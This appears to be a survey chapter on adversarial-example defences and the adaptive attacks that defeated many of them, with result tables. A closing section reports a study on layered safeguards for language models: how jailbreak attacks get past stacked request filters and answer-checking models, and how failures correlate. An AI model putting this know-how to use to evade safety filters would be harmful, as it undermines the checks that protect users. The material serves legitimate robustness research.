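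Blacklight's settings do not rule out such an attack. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, each pixel value can change by almost 13 on a scale of 0 to 255. If pixel values are spread evenly, changing them all by that much moves about a quarter of them across a rounding threshold. Most runs of 20 values then contain at least one changed rounded value, so most of the hashes change too. Two images within the budget can therefore have quite different fingerprints, but the attacker needs a search that works with such large changes.

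The defender could hide the rejections by returning misleading answers. Li and colleagues considered this but decided against it, partly because convincing false answers take a lot of computation. Honest users whose images triggered a false alarm would also get wrong answers without knowing it.

### Attacks that avoid the scores or the queries

AAA, the Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion all return the original label. An attacker who uses only the label is therefore attacking the undefended model, which limits how expensive these defences can make an attack. In Byun and colleagues' tests, with an L2 budget of 5, HopSkipJump succeeded on 64.0% of ImageNet images after 5,000 queries and on 99.6% after 20,000. At a hypothetical price of $1 per 1,000 queries, 20,000 queries would cost only $20 per image.

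A service could force attackers to use label-only attacks by returning no scores, so reshaping the scores is useful mainly when users need to know how confident the model is. Noise and Blacklight do hinder label-only attacks, but a patient attacker can average out the noise and an adaptive one can evade Blacklight.

None of these defences does much against a transfer attack, which needs no queries before the final submission. The attacker has already made the adversarial example by the time the defence returns misleading scores, Blacklight has no similar earlier queries to compare it with, and a little noise rarely changes the label of an example well past the decision boundary. Qin and colleagues leave out transfer attacks because they consider it unrealistic for an attacker to have the target's training data. This assumption is fair for some private systems, but not for a service built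 on public data or a public model.

Hybrid attacks use a substitute model to find promising directions and query the target to choose between them. Subspace Attack, which takes its directions from the gradients of substitute models, succeeded on every image against Byun and colleagues' noise defence. When they combined the noise with adversarial training, the attack's success rate was 42.4% after 20,000 queries. QueryNet, which trains three substitutes on the target's outputs, reduced AAA's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 49.6% within 2,500 queries, compared with 80.6% under Square Attack. In both attacks, the substitutes provided guidance that the attacker would otherwise have needed to get from the distorted outputs.

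## What do independent tests find when the attacker adapts?

Blacklight did well in its designers' tests, but an outside attack defeated it by exploiting its rejections. Many other defences have also done well in their designers' tests and then been defeated by outside attacks. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an attack on a defence that has changed since its last test is adaptive only if it accounts for the changes.

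### Joining weak defences together

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations with the Carlini-Wagner search, assuming the attacker knows everything about the system, and measured the L2 size of the perturbations.

The first combination was the detector version of feature squeezing, which here compares the classifier's outputs on the original image, a version with fewer colour levels and a smoothed version. The two squeezers should complement each other, because rounding colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The attack nevertheless succeeded on every image, with these mean perturbation sizes:

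| System | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing, 2 × 2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, with the comparison | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the combination required a perturbation 23% larger than colour rounding alone. On CIFAR-10, it seemed to require a smaller one. This is odd because an image that passes the comparison should nearly always also fool the classifier on the rounded version. The search against rounding alone must have missed smaller perturbations. Rounding leaves no useful gradient, so He and colleagues left rounding out of the search and kept any image that still worked once rounded. The figures are therefore upper limits on the perturbation an attacker needs.

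The second combination was an ensemble of 21 classifiers for the ten MNIST digits. One classifier covers all the digits, and each of the other 20 specialises in some of them. The attack summed the loss for the target digit over every member that could predict it. All of those members then classified every image as the wrong digit. The mean perturbation was 2.50, 81% larger than for a single network.

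The third combination joined three detectors that nobody had designed to work together, and rejected an image if any of them raised an alarm. He and colleagues turned the classifier and detectors into one model with an extra class, "adversarial", whose logit was

(D + 1) · (highest ordinary logit),

where D is the highest detector score and is positive when any detector raises an alarm. If the highest ordinary logit is 8 and D is 0.5, the extra class gets 12 and wins. If D is −0.5, it gets 4 and loses. The attacker can then run an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack towards any wrong class except the extra one. The mean perturbation on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.11 to 0.18.

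He and colleagues attribute this to transfer between the detectors. Examples made against either of the first two detectors fooled the third more than 90% of the time. Examples made against the third fooled the first two only 21% and 18% of the time, but a single search still got past all three with little added difficulty. Low transfer rates are therefore poor evidence that a joint attack will fail.

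### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

By 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually tried an adaptive attack on it themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that these tests had been too weak. They got past all thirteen, although some kept part of their robustness. These are some of the CIFAR-10 accuracies, at a budget of about 8/255 except for ADP:

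| Defence | How it works | Original test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | Makes the loss deliberately jagged | 50.0% | 0.2% |
| Error-correcting codes | Trains each member on a different grouping of the classes | 57% | under 5% |
| ADP, ε = 0.01 | Trains members to give different wrong answers | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% |
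| ME-Net, adversarially trained | Does the same | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference, adversarially trained | Blends the image with random other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | Picks the class with the highest detector score | 55% | 37% |

Where accuracy stayed above zero, the defences had added little or no robustness. The network behind mixup inference kept 42.5% accuracy without the blending, which added little more than a percentage point. ME-Net made adversarial training less effective, since the same network keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone. Its designers had trained it against an attack that didn't average over the random deletions, so the model never learned to resist the stronger examples that averaging produces.

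A detector called "The Odds are Odd" shows how an attacker can satisfy a hidden condition without targeting it directly. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits shift too much. Standard attacks are easy to detect this way. Noise easily changes the label of Carlini-Wagner examples, while projected gradient descent produces unusually confident examples whose confidence drops sharply under noise. The new attack took a genuine image xₜ from another class and minimised

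‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖₂²,

so that the altered image x′ had the logits of an ordinary image. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. A version that checked ten kinds of noise did worse and caught 10%, because more checks cause more false alarms and the defender has to loosen each threshold to compensate. When the attackers also averaged their objective over the noise, the detector caught none.

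The untried attack on collaborative multi-task training has the same form, because it would copy both sets of logits from a genuine image. It might work less well there because collaborative multi-task training includes adversarial training and, according to the 2020 study, matching logits is hard on adversarially trained models.

The defence with one detector per class failed for a different reason. Its designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. But a perturbation can do this by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the answer unchanged. The new attack targeted one wrong class at a time and raised that class's score relative to the others. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about another point, which suggests that the true figure is close to 37%.

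Tramèr, Carlini and their colleagues advise testers to keep the attack simple. It should be as close as possible to gradient descent on the whole defence, and any increase in the loss should bring the attack closer to success. Testers should add complexity only when the simple version fails, check that the search has converged, and try a very different method if it stalls. They also insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack was only partly successful against two defences that they broke completely. For any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so surviving an attack designed for an earlier defence is only a basic check.

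Some of the ideas behind the broken defences may still be useful. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, changed the architecture of the error-correcting ensembles and made the members more diverse. They report that these ensembles resist adaptive attacks better than ordinary ensembles do, and that adversarial training improves robustness further. However, they designed these tests themselves, as the proposers of the original defence did.

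### Do the same defences stop black-box attackers?

A defence that fails against white-box attacks could still protect a service that hides its model. *Beware the Black-Box* tested nine defences this way, including several from the 2020 study. The attacker has between 1% and 100% of the training images, sends them to the defended model and trains a substitute on the labels that come back. The attacker then runs six attacks on the substitute, including Carlini-Wagner, and transfers the results. The study measures the gain from each defence as

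accuracy under attack with the defence − accuracy under the same attack without it.

Against an attacker with all the training data, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points on each dataset. Under a momentum attack on CIFAR-10, ADP and k-Winners-Take-All did about as well as an undefended network or slightly worse. Error-correcting codes did worse than no defence unless the attacker had only 1% of the data. With all ten groups of transformations, the barrage of random transforms cut clean accuracy to about 48% and usually made the network easier to fool.

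The Odds are Odd gained 31.9 points on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with all the training data, although the attacker in the white-box test, who had full access, had evaded it every time. Rejecting inputs also makes it harder to train a substitute model, because the attacker gets no usable label for a rejected image. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the gain averaged only 2.3 points.

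The best result came from BUZz, an ensemble in which each member applies its own secret, fixed transformation and the system answers only if all members agree. With eight members, it gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 80.9 on Fashion-MNIST, but clean accuracy fell by 17 and 16 points. Three of the study's four researchers had also proposed BUZz, so this evidence isn't independent. The attacker's substitute model was a single small network with four convolutional layers, and an attacker who trained a whole ensemble with guessed transformations might do better. The study leaves out attacks that refine an image through queries, on the grounds that a little noise can stop them.

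Transformations can help for reasons that have little to do with the number of models. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) examined an ensemble with one member for each of 72 transformations in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*. When the transformations were reversible, such as flips and rotations, adversarial examples made on one member with projected gradient descent fooled another 59.7% of the time on average. Attacking a single member cut the whole ensemble's accuracy to 32.6% on average.

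With irreversible transformations, such as blurring and compression, accuracy stayed at around 50%, and adding members made little difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes mainly from these transformations. However, they tested those members only with transferred examples, because they couldn't carry a perturbation back through the transformation to the original image. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from the weaker attack. Approximating each transformation with a smooth function, as in backward pass differentiable approximation, would make the test harder.

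### How adversarial training compares

Adversarial training also protects models against black-box attacks, although most of its tests assume a white-box attacker. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran 13 black-box attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255. All but two of the attacks fooled the undefended network on more than 40% of images. None reached 17% on the adversarially trained one. These are the success rates of four of them:

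| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| LGV, which transfers from variants of a substitute | 90.1% | 2.9% |
| TREMBA, which combines substitutes and queries | 89.6% | 3.6% |
| BASES, which also combines them | 81.1% | 2.8% |
| Square Attack, which only queries | over 40% | 16.1% |

With white-box access, AutoAttack fooled the same adversarially trained network on 43.8% of images. Hiding the model therefore made a large difference even without noise, a key or misleading scores. Tests of a defence aimed only at black-box attackers should measure how much protection it adds beyond hiding the model.

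Djilani and colleagues also tested nine robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The best, a large transformer, limited Square Attack to a success rate of 8.7% and every other black-box attack to under 2%. The second-ranked model combines a robust network with an ordinary one to improve clean accuracy. It did worse against several transfer attacks than much older models with standard adversarial training, probably because the attackers' substitute models resembled its ordinary network.

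The choice of substitute also affected success against the other robust models. Switching from ordinary to adversarially trained substitutes raised success against robust targets by about 6 points on average. BASES's success against the best transformer rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. This agrees with Awad and colleagues' results. On ordinary targets, however, Djilani and colleagues found that adversarially trained substitutes lowered success by 35 points on average, whereas Awad and colleagues found them slightly more effective. Awad and colleagues allowed perturbations four times as large, which may explain the difference.

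On CIFAR-10, RobustBench uses a budget of 8/255. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that tracks benchmark results, lists a top accuracy under attack of 71.1%, for a large adversarially trained network that Peng and colleagues published in 2023. CodeSOTA lists only three models, while RobustBench covers more than 120, so the top RobustBench score may be higher. Even 71.1% is about 27 points above the accuracy that the adversarially trained model from 2018 kept under AutoAttack.

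### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that seemed to match this level on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) combines random noise with an ensemble inside a single network. It works in three steps:

1. The system makes several copies of the image at different resolutions. It shrinks each copy, adds noise, enlarges it again and adds more noise, along with random changes such as small shifts in position and colour.
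2. One network processes all the copies together. Small extra classifiers read its intermediate layers, so that each layer gives its own set of logits.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines the logits in a way that stops any one layer from dominating.

CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, so every layer's favourite class scores 0. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and finally takes the third-highest remaining score for each class. Here is an invented example in which an attacker has strongly fooled one of four layers:

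| Layer | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Cat" after subtraction | "Dog" after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 4 (fooled) | 1 | 9 | −8 | 0 |

A plain average of the original logits gives 4.0 for "cat" and 4.25 for "dog", so the fooled layer makes "dog" win. Under CrossMax, the third-highest scores are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so "cat" wins. The second subtraction changes nothing here because each class already has a highest score of 0.

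The defence also passed an informal check that had been a good sign in the past. When someone starts from a blank image and changes it without limit until the model classifies it as a cat, the result has cat-like features. Attacks on many robust models give similar results, whereas those on ordinary networks tend to produce meaningless noise. The 2024 paper presents these interpretable attacks as a side-effect of robustness.

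Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. They plotted the loss on a small slice of the space around an image and saw many sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when they held the random values constant. To test the original attack, they retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time.

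CrossMax was the other obstacle. Its output depends on only a few of the scores at a time, which probably makes the gradient a poor guide to the others. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a plain average during the search, then sent the resulting examples to the real defence. Their main attack added one improvement at a time, with these accuracies at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
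| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search without CrossMax, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, adjusted steps and the Carlini-Wagner loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

A second attack, based on Auto-PGD, reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. If an image counts as broken when either attack succeeds, accuracy falls to 10.9% and 13.6%. The tests used only 100 images from each dataset, but the drops from 62% and 48% are too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues used the official code to train the models they attacked. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported somewhat better results for larger models and for versions with adversarial training, but they hadn't released those models, so these tests don't cover them.

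The first version of this evaluation contained a serious error. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so after k stages a pixel value could have changed by k times the budget of 8/255. Fort discovered the error, and Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack and withdrew their earlier claims about the defence's robustness. They put the excess at ten times the budget, while *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports perturbations of up to 160/255, or twenty times the budget.

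The table's figures come from the corrected version, which also includes results from another team that had been testing the defence at the same time. To avoid repeating the error, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images and used a separate program to check them against the originals and run them through the defence.

Fort points out that the defence keeps some robustness when the attack respects the budget, and the perturbations often look meaningful to people. Zhang and colleagues agree that some perturbations look meaningful, but they found others that don't. They see the case as evidence that interpretable perturbations are an unreliable sign of robustness, as ME-Net had already suggested.

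### Layered safeguards for language models

Companies that run language models often place several safeguards around them, such as a filter on requests and a second model that checks answers, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. This is the same argument as for an ensemble of classifiers. If two safeguards let a harmful request through with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both fail on the same input is

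p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) ),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each fails 20% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, both fail 13.6% of the time.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure this diversity for seven safeguards on two open-weight models. They distinguish three easily confused questions. The first is whether an attacker who adapts to each of two safeguards separately can get the same harmful requests past both. The second is whether both safeguards fail on exactly the same input, which is what the formula describes. The third is how often an attacker gets through the whole stack, which can't be inferred from either of the other answers.

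Some requests are easier to get answered whatever the safeguard, so testing whether safeguards share weaknesses requires a baseline. Here, the baseline was two separate runs of the same attack on an unprotected model, which succeeded on similar sets of requests, with a correlation of 0.62. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, and by at most 0.026, which is well within the uncertainty. It is therefore unclear from these data whether the safeguards share weaknesses of their own or the same requests are easy regardless of safeguard.

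Measuring safeguards one at a time also made the whole stack look better than it was. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more attacks got through than the separate measurements implied. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% implied by the separate measurements.

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that both diversity and the strength of a single safeguard depend on the stack, the attacker and the model under attack. The strongest safeguard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%, but a different kind succeeded against it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. Another safeguard reduced the first attack's success rate to 65% on one model but had no such effect on a model with stronger safety training.
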